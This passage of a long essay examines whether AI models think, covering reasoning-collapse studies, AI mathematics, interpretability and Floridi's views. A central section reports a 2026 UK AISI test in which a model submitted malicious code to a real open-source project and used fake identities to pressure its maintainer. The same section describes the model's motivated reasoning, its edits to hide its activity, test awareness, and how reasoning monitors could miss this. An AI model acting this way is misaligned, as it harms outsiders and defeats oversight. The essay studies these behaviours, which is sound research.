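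"The Illusion of Thinking" compared reasoning models with standard versions that answer directly. On the easiest puzzles, the standard models did as well or better and used fewer tokens. On harder ones, the reasoning models did better. On the hardest, the accuracy of both fell to zero. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's written reasoning on the Tower of Hanoi changed in a similar way as disks were added. With up to four disks, it often reached a correct solution early and then explored wrong ones. With five to seven, its later attempts tended to be better than its earlier ones. With eight or more, almost none of its attempts were correct. DeepSeek-R1 solved 18.2 per cent of the eight-disk puzzles, and its accuracy collapsed at nine.

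Three further results suggested that the length of the solutions did not fully explain the collapse. Near the point of failure, the models began to write less reasoning, although they had plenty of tokens left. Giving them the solution method to carry out made no real difference. They also went wrong early, typically around move 40 or 50 of the 255 needed for eight disks. In the river-crossing puzzle with three pairs, models often failed by the fourth move, although the full solution takes only 11. The team suspected that river puzzles of that size were rare in the training data, and concluded that current methods might be meeting "fundamental barriers to generalizable reasoning".

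### Slips or a failure to reason?

Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, objected that the experiment mistook a limit on output length for a failure of reasoning. He credits the AI model Claude Opus with most of the writing. Each move takes about ten tokens to write, so the full list for 13 disks takes about 82,000, which is over the limit. The list for eight disks takes only about 2,550, which is within it. An earlier version of the reply put the limit at six or seven disks because it assumed that models rewrote the whole list at every step. After correcting this, Lawsen argued that models cut their answers short before they have to, and cited one that stopped "to avoid making this too long".

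His objection about the river puzzles was more damaging. The Apple team had marked models down for failing to get six or more pairs across in a boat that holds three, which is impossible. Lawsen also asked several models for a short program that would print the solution for 15 disks. They nearly always got it right, though he ran too few trials for firm statistics.

Shojaee and colleagues dropped the impossible crossings and the towers of more than 12 disks but kept their conclusion, because the models had also failed at short, solvable puzzles. They also rejected the program as an answer, drawing on Searle's Chinese room to argue that a system can use tools well without understanding the problem. Even if they are right, this matters little for risk, because the people who deploy these models usually let them write and run code. In *Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning*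 (2026), leading models solved 1 per cent of the hardest problems in a different reasoning test without tools, and 88 per cent when they could run code.

Dellibarda Varela and colleagues tested both of Lawsen's main objections on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. To avoid long answers on the Tower of Hanoi, they asked for only a few moves at a time, each time starting from where the previous moves had left the disks. The model still failed at about eight disks. Two copies taking turns did worse, often moving disks back and forth legally but without making progress. On the river-crossing puzzle, however, the model reliably got 100 pairs across when the boat held four. It struggled most with five pairs and a boat for three, where very few sequences of moves work. Apple's conclusion about the Tower of Hanoi therefore held up, but its conclusion about the river crossing was partly the result of a badly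 chosen test.

A model's accuracy can collapse on longer puzzles because small errors accumulate, even if its ability to reason stays the same. If a model gets each move right with probability *p*, independently of the others, it completes *m* moves with probability *pᵐ*. At 99 per cent per move, it solves the Tower of Hanoi with five disks 73 per cent of the time, with eight disks 8 per cent of the time and with ten disks about once in 30,000 attempts.

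Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, found that this simple formula fits real models poorly, because their errors are not independent. They proposed that the mechanism by which a model attends to earlier tokens is slightly imprecise, that the imprecision builds up with the length of the task, and that the model picks a wrong token once it crosses a threshold. If *c* is the length of the task, their formula for accuracy is

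*a* = γ(*q*/2, *q*/(2*rc*²)) / Γ(*q*/2),

where *r* is a noise rate, *q* is roughly the number of ways to go wrong, and γ and Γ are the incomplete and ordinary gamma functions. Accuracy stays near 100 per cent for short tasks and then drops away.

Raju and Netrapalli tested their formula on eight tasks and three models, with about 200,000 prompts. One task was a Tower of Hanoi with a rule that dictates every move, so the model had nothing to work out. Accuracy still collapsed as it had in Apple's tests, and the formula fitted the results. This is good evidence that accumulated error is enough to cause a collapse. Apple also found that removing the randomness from the choice of each token did not help, which is consistent with this explanation because the imprecision that Raju and Netrapalli describe arises before that choice. Their formula does not explain why models write out less reasoning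 as the puzzles get harder.

If errors are the problem, engineers can correct them. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) reports a completed Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves, using GPT-4.1 mini, a small model without long written reasoning. In each call, the model received the strategy and the current position and had to supply one move. The system discarded rambling or badly formatted answers and kept asking until one move led the others by three votes. If a single answer is right with probability *p* and the required lead is *k*, the right move wins with probability of at least 1/(1 + ((1 − *p*)/*p*)ᵏ). With one error in a thousand answers and a lead of three, the vote goes wrong about once in a billion moves, so the whole run succeeds about 99.9 per cent of the time, whereas without voting it would have practically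 no chance.

The model did not have to discover the strategy, so the experiment provides little evidence about insight. But it does show that a system that people build from a model doesn't necessarily share the weaknesses the model has when working alone.

### Theorems and coffee mugs

On 20 May 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that one of its models had disproved a conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős. In 1946, Erdős asked how many pairs among *n* points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. He believed that the maximum grows only slightly faster than *n*. According to the blog Computational Complexity (2026), the model proved that for some fixed ε > 0 and infinitely many *n*, there is a set of *n* points with at least *n*^(1+ε) such pairs. The paper has no human co-authors, though people ran the model and checked the proof. Tim Gowers, a Fields Medal winner, called the result a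 "milestone in AI mathematics", according to Ars Technica's *An OpenAI model solved a famous math problem that stumped humans* (2026).

In July an AI model helped to refute the Jacobian conjecture. The conjecture was that if a quantity called the Jacobian determinant is a nonzero constant for a polynomial map, then another polynomial map can undo it. A nonzero determinant guarantees that the map can be undone near each point, so the question was whether it can also be undone as a whole. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, worked with the model Claude Fable and then announced a three-dimensional map that meets the condition but cannot be undone as a whole. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026) confirmed the counterexample with a computer proof checker in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*.

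The barriers that Apple researchers reported in 2025 did not keep later models from doing original mathematics, but models still fail some easy questions. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people can answer, such as how many mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in families of four close variants. Each model answered every question six times, and the researchers used the results to estimate how often it would get all four variants right four times in a row, for a total of 16 correct answers.

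The five best models answered 96 to 98 per cent of the questions correctly on a single try, but achieved the run of 16 correct answers in an average of 86 per cent of the families. Among all 18 models, the share of families with such a run ranged from 18.6 per cent to 92.4 per cent, the score of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. Nearly every model got at least one answer right in nearly every family, so few of these failures mean that a model lacked the ability altogether.

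Visual mistakes made up 73 per cent of the wrong answers, and more reasoning did little to prevent them. With more effort, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon improved from 55 to 97.5 per cent on families of mathematical and rule-following questions, but only from 67 to 70 per cent on visual ones. People, by contrast, did worst on logical deduction, which the models almost always got right, and were much better at counting objects.

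The researchers chose questions that at least one model had already failed, so the scores overstate how often models fail in everyday use. People working without tools answered 90.8 per cent of the original questions correctly, fewer than the best models did, and nobody measured how consistently people would answer the variants.

### What researchers find inside

Right and wrong answers are indirect evidence of thinking. Interpretability researchers look for more direct evidence by tracing the computations inside a model. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku writes rhyming couplets. When the first line ended in "grab it", activity representing "rabbit" appeared inside the model before it began the second line. When the researchers suppressed that activity, the model ended the line with "habit" instead.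 The model had represented a goal and worked towards it, which is thinking in the functional sense.

The same study found that the model's account of its own working can be wrong. To add 36 and 59, the model estimated the sum along one path and computed the last digit along another. Asked how it had done this, it described carrying the one, the method taught in school. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025), Lindsey inserted the activity for a particular concept into a model and asked whether it noticed anything unusual. Claude Opus 4.1 detected and named the concept about 20 per cent of the time under the best conditions. That is more often than chance would explain, but far too rarely for anyone to rely on a model's reports about itself. In December 2026, Anthropic's interpretability team acknowledged in its *Interpretability team priorities update* that a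 complete account of a model's mechanisms had proved difficult.

These findings don't show whether models understand in the full sense. The activity for "rabbit" shapes what the model writes, but it could do so even if the model had no inner grasp of what a rabbit is. Someone who agrees with Searle can regard that activity as one more symbol. A correct report about a planted concept shows that the model's internal state caused the report, but the same might be true of a system that experiences nothing.

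### Two bad inferences

AI's failure at puzzles shows that it is harmless only if doing harm requires the ability the puzzles test. Some harms might require it. For example, an unreliable machine would have great difficulty carrying out a secret thousand-step plan that any mistake would expose. In 2025 the Apple result was a reasonable basis for worrying less about such harms, though error correction and tools have since weakened it.

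Other harms require only one success. If a system breaks into a computer network in one attempt out of a hundred, 300 independent attempts give it a 95 per cent chance of getting in at least once. If each try succeeds with probability *p*, an attacker cares about the chance of at least one success in *k* tries, 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ, while a hospital that relies on the same system cares about the chance that every try succeeds, *pᵏ*. A system can therefore be too unreliable for the hospital but good enough for the attacker.

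Proving theorems doesn't show that a machine thinks as people do, either. It is hard to deny that a system that finds a new counterexample is thinking in the functional sense. But a proof checker examines only the result, not how the system reached it, just as Turing's interrogator saw only the winning rook move. In *Jacobian Conjecture*, Zepeda-Rodriguez, Kreinovich and Nguyen complain that the AI gave no explanation of its counterexample. They could explain why certain terms appear in it, but not why those terms have the coefficients they do.

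In Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet*, the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman says that AIs can work longer than mathematicians and in "more treacherous waters" without being overwhelmed. OpenAI's Sébastien Bubeck adds that the model that refuted Erdős invented nothing fundamentally new. Many human mathematicians also succeed by persisting with known tools, so that alone would not set the model apart from them. The reversed order of difficulty in Humanity's First Exam is better evidence that models and people work differently.

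### The risk of uneven reliability

This difference makes AI hard to supervise. An employer can safely assume that a person who proves theorems can also count mugs, because in people the two abilities go together. An employer who assumes the same of a model will give it work it cannot do reliably and see little reason to check the results.

Suppose a hospital uses a model to read 5,000 handwritten drug charts a day, and it gets 99.9 per cent of them right. It misreads five charts a day, and the nurse who has checked hundreds of correct readings is no longer looking closely. The mistakes may also be hard to spot. In about 40 per cent of the failures that Kelly and colleagues examined, the answer was off by one or had a single wrong element.

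Testing beforehand might not catch the problem. When one of the better models failed in a family of questions, it usually failed on only one of the four variants, so a tester who tried only the other three would have missed the failure. A second model is not a dependable safeguard either. In one family, 15 of the 18 models failed on the same variant. Voting worked for the Tower of Hanoi because the errors were mostly independent, but it cannot correct a mistake that most of the voters share.

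Such accidents depend on high capability, because the hospital would never have given the charts to a system that misread half of them.

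## A 2026 security test: when it matters what a model believed

In July 2026, an AI model tried to deceive and harm strangers in order to succeed at a task. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI, had asked Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 to break into a simulated network and retrieve a protected piece of data as a cybersecurity exercise. Mythos 5 had internet access and used it to look for a way in. It submitted malicious code to a real open-source project, whose code anyone can read and propose changes to. It also created fake identities to pressure the project's maintainer, who decides which changes to accept, into approving the code.

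The maintainer refused. According to UK AISI's *Incident Report*, published in August, the institute ran the exercise 122 times with seven models. In 10 of those runs, models took a total of 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 overstepped in nine of its 43 runs. The institute found no evidence of real-world harm, but admitted that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented it.

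AISI's own choices contributed to the behaviour. It had deliberately left internet access on and switched off the developers' safeguards against hacking, and it had not told the models to leave outsiders alone. In some runs, a faulty prompt also led the model to conclude that no permitted solution existed. But the faulty prompt cannot be the whole explanation, because the same behaviour occurred in some runs where the model had all the instructions it needed.

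People could tell that something had gone wrong without a theory of machine thinking. The institute's security staff noticed unusual data leaving one of its systems, and the maintainer noticed bad code.

Explaining the attack, or preventing the next one, is much harder without mental vocabulary. In August the institute could not say when the model "understood it was taking real world action", or how far it believed it was in a fictional test. The remedy depends on the answer. If Mythos 5 mistook the maintainer for a character in the exercise, people could prevent such attacks by telling models clearly what is real. If it represented the maintainer as a real person and attacked anyway, telling it more would not help, and Anthropic would have to change what it does with that information. If harm never came up in its reasoning, Anthropic could train it to check for harm. These are questions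 about thinking in the functional sense, because they concern what the model represented and how that affected its actions.

Anthropic's verdict on the incident also depends partly on what the model believed. The company called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty", a phrase that appears in Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026). The identities were fake whatever the model believed about the person they were meant to fool. But people don't usually call a player dishonest for bluffing a character in a game, so how severe the dishonesty was depends on whether Mythos 5 thought it was playing one.

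### Replaying the attack

To find out, AISI researchers Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, went back to the moment just before Mythos 5 submitted the code. On long tasks, the full record becomes too long for a model to handle, so the model periodically writes a summary of its work and continues from that. The researchers edited one of these summaries. They replaced misleading words such as "persona", then added as many as 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the exercise and that the internet was real.

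In some runs from each version, they let the model continue its task for up to 50 turns, while another program simulated the responses to its actions so that nothing reached the internet. In others, they asked the model about the maintainer instead. They tried nine versions, with 0 to 16 additions, and let each model continue from each version 25 times.

After about four additions, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that the attack was outside the exercise and would harm a real person, but it went on attacking just as often. With all 16 additions, it carried out, attempted or prepared some further harmful action against the maintainer in each of the 25 runs.

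This counts heavily against the idea that Mythos 5 attacked only because it was misinformed. If it had, telling it that the maintainer was real should have made an attack much less likely, but it attacked about as often whether or not it was told. A mistake of this kind is easier to excuse in some other incidents. Anthropic investigated cases in which people had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, when a misconfiguration had connected it to the real internet.

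The researchers then added a section to the summary that explicitly told Mythos 5 not to attack. It still attacked in 3 of 25 runs, which they rightly found concerning. But the fall from 25 attacks to 3 is at least as informative, because sixteen pieces of information about the maintainer had made no visible difference. Mythos 5 seems to have been much more willing to treat an order as a limit on its task than to treat harm to a stranger as one.

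While it was working, the model often wrote that the maintainer was part of the simulation, sometimes after reading the opposite, so it would still be too simple to say that it knew the maintainer was real and attacked anyway. The researchers also questioned the model after every turn in the 25 runs with all 16 additions. The longer the attack went on, the more often it answered that the maintainer wasn't real, though it had learned nothing to justify this. Another model reviewed what Mythos 5 had seen during those runs and judged that the evidence counted against any link between the maintainer and the exercise in 18 of them, for a link in one, and neither way in the other six.

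Mythos 5's answer to a question at the start differed from what it wrote in the middle of the job, and its actions matched what it wrote mid-job better than they matched its earlier answer. So it did not have one consistent belief about the maintainer. People can be inconsistent in this way too. A smoker, for example, may explain the risks of smoking and still smoke.

### Arguments for a convenient conclusion

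Järviniemi and colleagues collected 15 bad arguments that models gave for thinking the maintainer was simulated. In the most common, the model inferred that the maintainer was an AI because the project contained instructions for an AI coding assistant. But many human programmers use such assistants. Another argument was that no responsible person would design an exercise that required attacking a stranger, so the stranger must be part of the exercise. This assumes that the exercise required the attack. Mythos 5 also cited the date, 2026, as a sign that its surroundings were artificial.

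All the clearly invalid arguments supported the conclusion that would let the model carry on. Mythos 5 also produced more of them than less capable Anthropic models did, so a lack of ability doesn't explain them. The researchers concluded that it was probably using a form of "motivated reasoning", in which the conclusion depends partly on what would let the model finish its task acceptably. They suspect that training rewarded this kind of reasoning, but they call their evidence indirect because they lacked details of how Anthropic trained the model.

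The one-sidedness of the errors is weaker evidence than it looks. The maintainer was real, so a model that said so had good arguments and little need for bad ones. The rise in false answers as the attack went on is stronger evidence, because what the model saw mostly supported the true answer.

If the diagnosis is right, it affects one of AI companies' main safeguards, a second model that reads the first one's reasoning and raises an alarm. A monitor that looks for admissions of harmful intent will not find any in the reasoning of a model that has convinced itself nobody will be hurt. Järviniemi and colleagues report Anthropic's finding that its monitor would probably have missed Mythos 5's behaviour in a separate incident, because the reasoning made the behaviour look acceptable.

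### How the other models compared

Most of the other models were also inconsistent in the replays. Six of the seven in the main comparison often attacked in situations where, when asked, they said that attacking would harm real people. The seventh, Anthropic's newer Opus 5.5, did not attack. The result depends somewhat on the wording of the question. When the researchers asked whether the maintainer was real, instead of whether a real person would be harmed, only Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 showed a clear gap between what they said and what they did.

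The researchers also built 100 new simulated scenarios, each with a permitted target and a record of failed attempts to break into it. They measured how often each of eight models tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider instead. For cases where a model did not try this, they identified the reason that usually appeared in its written reasoning.

| Model | Runs in which it tried to deliver malicious code | Usual reason for not doing so |
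|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | 32% | Outside the task, or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 (Anthropic) | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 7% | Outside the task, or harmful |
| Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 1% | Outside the task, or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 (Anthropic) | 0.3% | Outside the task, or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 0% | Outside the task, or harmful |
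| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | 0% | Practical obstacles |

GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 have the same perfect score, so they would be rated equally safe on their actions alone. But GPT-5.5 mostly held back because it met or expected obstacles, while Opus 5.5 mostly held back because the attack was out of bounds. If those stated reasons are accurate, GPT-5.5 is more likely to attack when an attack becomes easier. The replays fit this prediction, since GPT-5.5 often carried on with the attack after Mythos 5 had done much of the preparation.

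Opus 5.5's score has a different weakness: the model may have behaved well because it suspected a test. In just 2 per cent of runs, Mythos 5 considered that someone might be testing its *alignment*, meaning whether it reliably acts as its developers intend. The newer Anthropic models considered this far more often. The researchers could not tell how much of the improvement came from better values and how much from suspecting a test. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) describes AISI and Anthropic as disagreeing over whether training or awareness of being tested explains the newer models' behaviour.

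GPT-6 Astra presents the reverse problem. In 89 per cent of runs, it correctly wrote that the responses to its actions were fabricated. Perhaps it would be more careful with a real person. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend taking such attacks seriously anyway, because they still broke the rules of the task and because models also write that they are in a simulation when they are not. OpenAI found such statements in 0.76 per cent of its models' internal working traffic.

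Researchers can look for awareness of testing inside a model as well as in what it writes, using interpretability methods like those that revealed the planned rhyme in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Anthropic did this for Mythos 5.2, a later model. In 43 per cent of its test transcripts, internal evidence linked a specific choice the model made to its treating the situation as a test, compared with 35 per cent for Mythos 5.1. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, a post on the forum LessWrong, cheema (2026) complains that Anthropic gave little or no indication of how, or how much, this awareness changed the model's behaviour. The complaint is reasonable because a model might become more careful when it suspects a test or, like Mythos 5, less careful when it decides that nobody is real.

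In the *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1, published on 1 September, Anthropic had already raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm by misaligned models from "very low" to "low". It attributed the change to greater uncertainty after the incidents in cybersecurity tests.

### Lessons from a chimpanzee

Some researchers think this kind of work attributes too much to machines. Christopher Summerfield and colleagues (2025), who were themselves at AISI, argue this in *Lessons from a Chimp*. They compare research on *scheming*, where an AI system covertly and strategically pursues goals its developers did not intend, to the attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes human language.

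The most famous of the apes was Washoe, a chimpanzee who learned signs from American Sign Language. When she saw a swan, she reportedly signed "water" and then "bird", and admirers took this as a new compound word. The psychologist Herbert Terrace pointed out that she might have named the water and then the bird. Terrace had set out to show that his chimpanzee, Nim Chimpsky, could form sentences. In 1979, after studying video recordings, he concluded that many of Nim's signs imitated or responded to signs his teachers had just made.

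Summerfield and colleagues argue that researchers studying scheming have repeated the main mistakes of that period: they are too quick to see human traits in another kind of agent, rely too much on striking anecdotes, and lack a clear theory of what they are looking for. They want researchers to state hypotheses in advance, compare results with proper controls, and be more careful with words such as "wants" and "pretends".

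The original incident is weak evidence of what Mythos 5 was thinking, not much better than the story of Washoe's swan. It is a vivid story about one system in unusual conditions, and readers naturally fill in a villain's motives. According to AISI's August report, when someone publicly challenged the malicious code, the model edited its earlier activity to look harmless. That would suggest a guilty conscience in a person, but for a model it could be one more step towards getting the code approved.

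The October investigation withstands criticism much better because it has the comparisons that the critics ask for. The researchers varied only the information about the maintainer, gave different models the same starting point, and counted the results. They were also fairly restrained in their language, mostly reporting what Mythos 5 "stated" and not claiming to have found a secret goal. Their best guess is that the model was trying to complete the task people had given it, which would fall short of scheming.

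The comparison with Nim still shows a weakness in the replays. Each replay started from a summary of an attack already under way, and language models tend to continue what they are given, so the summary may have cued the models as Nim's teachers cued him. This probably explains much of what some models did. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 often continued the attack in the replays but almost never carried one out in the 100 new scenarios. Cueing cannot explain everything, because Opus 5.5 received the same summaries and did not attack. It also does not explain what Mythos 5 did in the new scenarios. The record there described only failed attempts on the permitted target, but Mythos 5 went as far as attempting delivery in 60 per cent of them.

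The evidence is also weaker because Opus 5, one of the models tested, ran the simulations and classified the results. Human checks on a large random sample would make the numbers more convincing.

### When a mental word earns its place

Even with good controls, someone might object to saying that a model "took the maintainer for a real person". In *The Intentional Stance* (1987), the philosopher Daniel Dennett defended such language without relying on consciousness. He distinguished three ways to predict what a thing will do. We can work from its physical make-up, as an engineer might by tracing the currents in a chess computer. We can work from its design, assuming that it will do what its makers built it to do. Or we can take the *intentional stance* and treat it as a rational agent, working out what it ought to believe and want in its position and predicting that it will act accordingly.

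A player who assumes that a chess computer wants to win can often predict its next move. Nobody could trace the computer's electrical currents fast enough to do the same. Dennett held that if we can predict a system's behaviour reliably and in detail by treating it as having beliefs and desires, then it really has them, because there is nothing more to having them. Searle would reply that the computer merely behaves as if it had them, but both views lead to the same predictions about its moves.

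Critics usually object that Dennett attributes beliefs too readily. On his view, even a thermostat "believes" that the room is cold and "wants" it warmer. Dennett accepted this, but the mental words add nothing in that case, because a description of the switch predicts everything the thermostat will do. The case for attributing beliefs to Mythos 5 is much stronger, because its designers cannot trace its behaviour through its billions of internal connections, and the description "it does what Anthropic trained it to do" did not predict an attack on a stranger.

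Dennett's standard also gives Summerfield and colleagues much of what they want, because a claim about a belief has to make predictions that can turn out to be wrong. If Mythos 5 attacked because it mistakenly believed the maintainer was simulated, it should have stopped when it had better information. It did not stop, so that explanation needs to be replaced or at least heavily revised.

A better explanation is that the model's judgement of who is real is biased towards whatever helps it finish the task. But the researchers arrived at this explanation after seeing the results, so it needs to predict new ones. One prediction they could test is that Mythos 5 will judge the same evidence about the same maintainer more fairly when attacking would not help with its task. If the model gave the same bad arguments even then, "motivated" would be the wrong word, and Anthropic would have to look for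 a more general fault in how the model weighs evidence.

A risk assessor can test many questions about thinking in this way, including whether a model distinguishes a test from real work, whether it represents a possible harm, and whether doing so changes what it does. Other questions affect the result only if their answers change what the model does, as Russell's test showed for consciousness. Whether Mythos 5 felt anything as it wrote to the maintainer, or understood from its own experience what it is like to be deceived, may still matter a great deal morally.

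## Two middle positions on the speed of AI: Floridi, and "AI as Normal Technology"

The danger from AI depends partly on how fast its capabilities grow and how fast people adopt it. Good expected machines to far surpass people soon after one of them could design its own successor, while Searle saw no danger from the machines themselves, however fast they improved. Luciano Floridi, a philosopher of information then at Oxford, rejected both views in 2015. The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor rejected them again in 2025, with ten more years of evidence. All three expect computers to change the world a great deal without becoming conscious or rapidly surpassing human intelligence.

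### Two churches

In *Singularitarians, AItheists, and Why the Problem with Artificial Intelligence is H.A.L*, Floridi divided the people who argue about AI into two churches. "Singularitarians" believe that a superintelligence will probably appear in the foreseeable future, that it may dominate humanity, and that people alive now have a duty to prevent this. "AItheists" believe that computers only shuffle symbols, so real AI cannot exist and there is nothing to worry about. Floridi put Searle among the AItheists. Floridi thought both churches were wasting their time on whether machines can think, a question Turing had discarded.

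Floridi granted the Singularitarians that a superintelligence is logically possible. But so is inheriting $10 million from a relative you have never heard of, and nobody plans their spending around that. Someone who already feels unwell has a reason to think she may be sick tomorrow. Floridi thought that people who feared superintelligence had no comparable evidence.

He also granted that if a superintelligence did appear, "we would be in deep trouble", and joked that the same was true of the Four Horsemen of the Apocalypse. So he disagreed with Bostrom mainly about how likely such a machine is, and new evidence can change that estimate.

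Some Singularitarians argued from Moore's law, which says that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Floridi answered with a joke from The Economist. The average turkey weighed 13.2 pounds in 1929 and more than 30 pounds by 2014. If that trend continued, turkeys would be as big as people in 150 years and would dwarf the planet within 6,000. Growth that looks exponential may follow an S-shaped curve, which rises steeply and then levels off.

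The usual formula for an S-curve is *x*(*t*) = *L*/(1 + e^(−*k*(*t* − *t*₀))), where *L* is the ceiling, *k* sets the speed and *t*₀ is the halfway point. Long before *t*₀ the curve is almost exactly exponential, so we can learn very little about *L* from early measurements. That is a good reason not to extrapolate a trend for ever, but no reason to expect a low ceiling. A turkey can't grow to the size of a planet because its legs and heart couldn't support it. Nobody has found a similar reason for machine ability to level off at the human level, and in chess it passed that level without levelling off there.

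Floridi's dismissal therefore rested on a different claim, that "we have no idea how we may begin to engineer it". One of his reasons was that scientists understand little about the brain. Engineers have since built language models without understanding the brain much better, so our ignorance of the brain was weaker evidence than it seemed.

### "No cleverer than a toaster"

Floridi agreed with Searle that computers understand nothing in the full sense of the word, but he drew the opposite lesson. Machines were doing more and more tasks better than people, he wrote, "despite being no cleverer than a toaster", just as a dishwasher can wash dishes better than a person without thinking better. This was possible because people had *enveloped* the world, filling it with devices and data until it suited machines. Car makers, for example, build a factory around their robots so that the robots can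 hardly go wrong.

He thought the danger was that people would misuse these machines and harm much of humanity and the planet. The "H.A.L" in his title stands for "Humanity At Large", as opposed to HAL, the murderous computer in the film *2001: A Space Odyssey*. *Should we be afraid of AI?*, his 2016 reworking of the essay, adds the example of Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft put on Twitter. Within 16 hours, Tay had picked up so much abuse from users that it was denying the Holocaust, and Microsoft withdrew it.

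Searle reviewed Floridi's book *The 4th Revolution* together with Bostrom's, and took Floridi to believe in real AI and to think that reality is made of information. Floridi protested in a letter to The New York Review of Books, writing that digital systems cannot think or know, and that the pressing problem is what our surroundings are "gradually enabling them to achieve". He also rejected Searle's division of the world into observer-independent and observer-relative features, because some features depend on both the thing and the observer. Whether something is food depends on the substance and on the animal that eats it, but sand is never food. A train timetable likewise informs only someone who can read it, though not just any marks on paper would do.

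Searle replied by quoting the book, which suggests that "what is real is informational". If Floridi now meant only that people's concepts of the world are informational, Searle said, that was trivial, because all concepts give information. Searle had the stronger argument about metaphysics, but the two men largely agreed on the points that affect the danger from computers. Both denied that computers have minds, and both expected the harm to come from people. But Floridi saw more clearly how much a machine without a mind could still change.

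### What became of the predictions

In *Humans have nothing to fear from intelligent machines*, Floridi (2016) reported "no progress" towards passing Turing's test. In the 2015 Loebner Prize, an annual contest based on the test, a judge said that a car could not fit in a parking space because it was too small, and asked what was too small. The program that won that year's consolation prize replied that it was not a walking encyclopaedia. Floridi promised to eat a plateful of aubergine, which he hated, if a program won the contest's gold medal before 16 July 2018, but none did.

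Any current chatbot can answer the judge's question, and Narayanan and Kapoor write that language models can "arguably" pass the test. Floridi also compared existing smart technologies to climbing a tree, which is no step towards the moon. He may have been right about the machines he named, since today's language models do not descend from Deep Blue or his robot vacuum cleaner. But his broader verdict that any concern about superintelligence was "laughable" now looks wrong. A system that refutes a conjecture of Erdős thinks in the functional sense, unlike a toaster, and people who fear superintelligence can point to such symptoms.

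Floridi's idea of enveloping has held up better. Mathematics suits machines about as well as any subject can, because a program can check every step of a proof, and the same models that prove theorems still miscount coffee mugs. But enveloping doesn't explain everything these models do, since Claude Mythos 5 attacked an open-source project that nobody had adapted to suit it.

Floridi denies that machines understand in the full sense. This view does not depend on AI progress, because he never based it on the machines' performance. His views that a bare possibility is no reason for alarm, and that people are responsible for the machines they build and use, do not depend on AI progress either.

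### Does fear of extinction distract people?

Floridi called the fear of superintelligence "irresponsibly distracting". He saw it as a worry for comfortable people in rich countries, who were forgetting poverty, famine, terrorism and environmental disasters. Critics still make this complaint. Sinha (2026), in *Artificial or 'Super Intelligent'?*, wrote that safety concerns had "completely hijacked" public discussion of AI in September, as they had about once a year since a 2023 open letter called for a pause on large AI experiments. El Louadi (2025), in *Humanity in the Age of AI*, added that the distraction benefits the few companies that control most of the world's computing power.

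In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) turned the complaint into a formal argument to test it. The first premise is that talk of existential risk increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy debates while they argue for self-regulation, lets companies steer discussion towards the future, and leads politicians to legislate for systems that do not exist yet. The second is that these effects distract people from the harm AI does now. For each effect, they asked whether it exists, whether talk of existential risk causes it, and whether it would distract anyone.

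They found little support. Investment in generative AI grew almost eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion, but the success of ChatGPT explains both the investment and the worry. AI executives have great influence over policy, but so do executives in many other industries, and those in tobacco and energy gained theirs while playing down risks. In 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom of California signed several bills about deepfakes and vetoed one about catastrophic risks. Swoboda and colleagues accept that some trade-offs exist. For instance, removing bias from training data might do nothing to prevent a catastrophe.

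Their evidence is better than the critics'. It suggests that attention to present harms held steady or grew while fear of extinction spread, but it cannot show whether that attention would have grown more without the fear. Fear of extinction could therefore still have been a distraction. Risto Uuk, one of the lead authors, works for the Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 letter.

Even good evidence that the fear of superintelligence is a distraction would not show that the risk is small. Whether the distraction is justified depends on whether the danger is real. Floridi could call the fear irresponsible only because he had already decided that superintelligence was implausible.

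Swoboda and colleagues also examine an argument close to his conclusion about humanity at large. It holds that AI could threaten human existence only through human failings, such as greed, carelessness or poor foresight, and that people already have good reasons to correct those failings, so they have little need to study superintelligence as well. Swoboda and colleagues reply that if every careless handover to a machine counts as a human failing, so does the cause of almost any technological disaster, and the claim is true but useless. People may also need to study the frightening scenarios to learn which failings matter. The owner of Wiener's bottle factory made an ordinary human mistake, but nobody could have warned him without knowing what such a machine does with a badly chosen goal.

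### From capability to power

Narayanan and Kapoor worked out a more detailed middle position in *AI as Normal Technology*, which the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025. They call AI "normal" because they see it as a tool people can and should keep under control, and they expect its effects to arrive over decades. The term doesn't mean minor, since they also count electricity and the internet as normal technologies.

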